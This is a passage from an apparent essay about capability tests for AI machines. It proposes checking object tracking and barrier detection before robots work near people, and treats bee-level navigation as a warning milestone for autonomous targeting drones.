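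Such tests may soon be needed. Jo reports that the speakers at LeCun's Seoul meeting urged Korea to put AI quickly into factories, ships and machinery. Before a company lets a machine work near people, it could check that the machine tracks hidden objects, detects transparent barriers and predicts that unsupported objects will fall.

For some dangers, a machine matching an animal's ability could be an early warning. Someone worried about drones that find their targets without a pilot has good reason to watch for machines that navigate as well as bees, because such drones depend on that ability. "Bee-level navigation" is still a more useful milestone than "bee-level AI", since the drones don't need a bee's other abilities.
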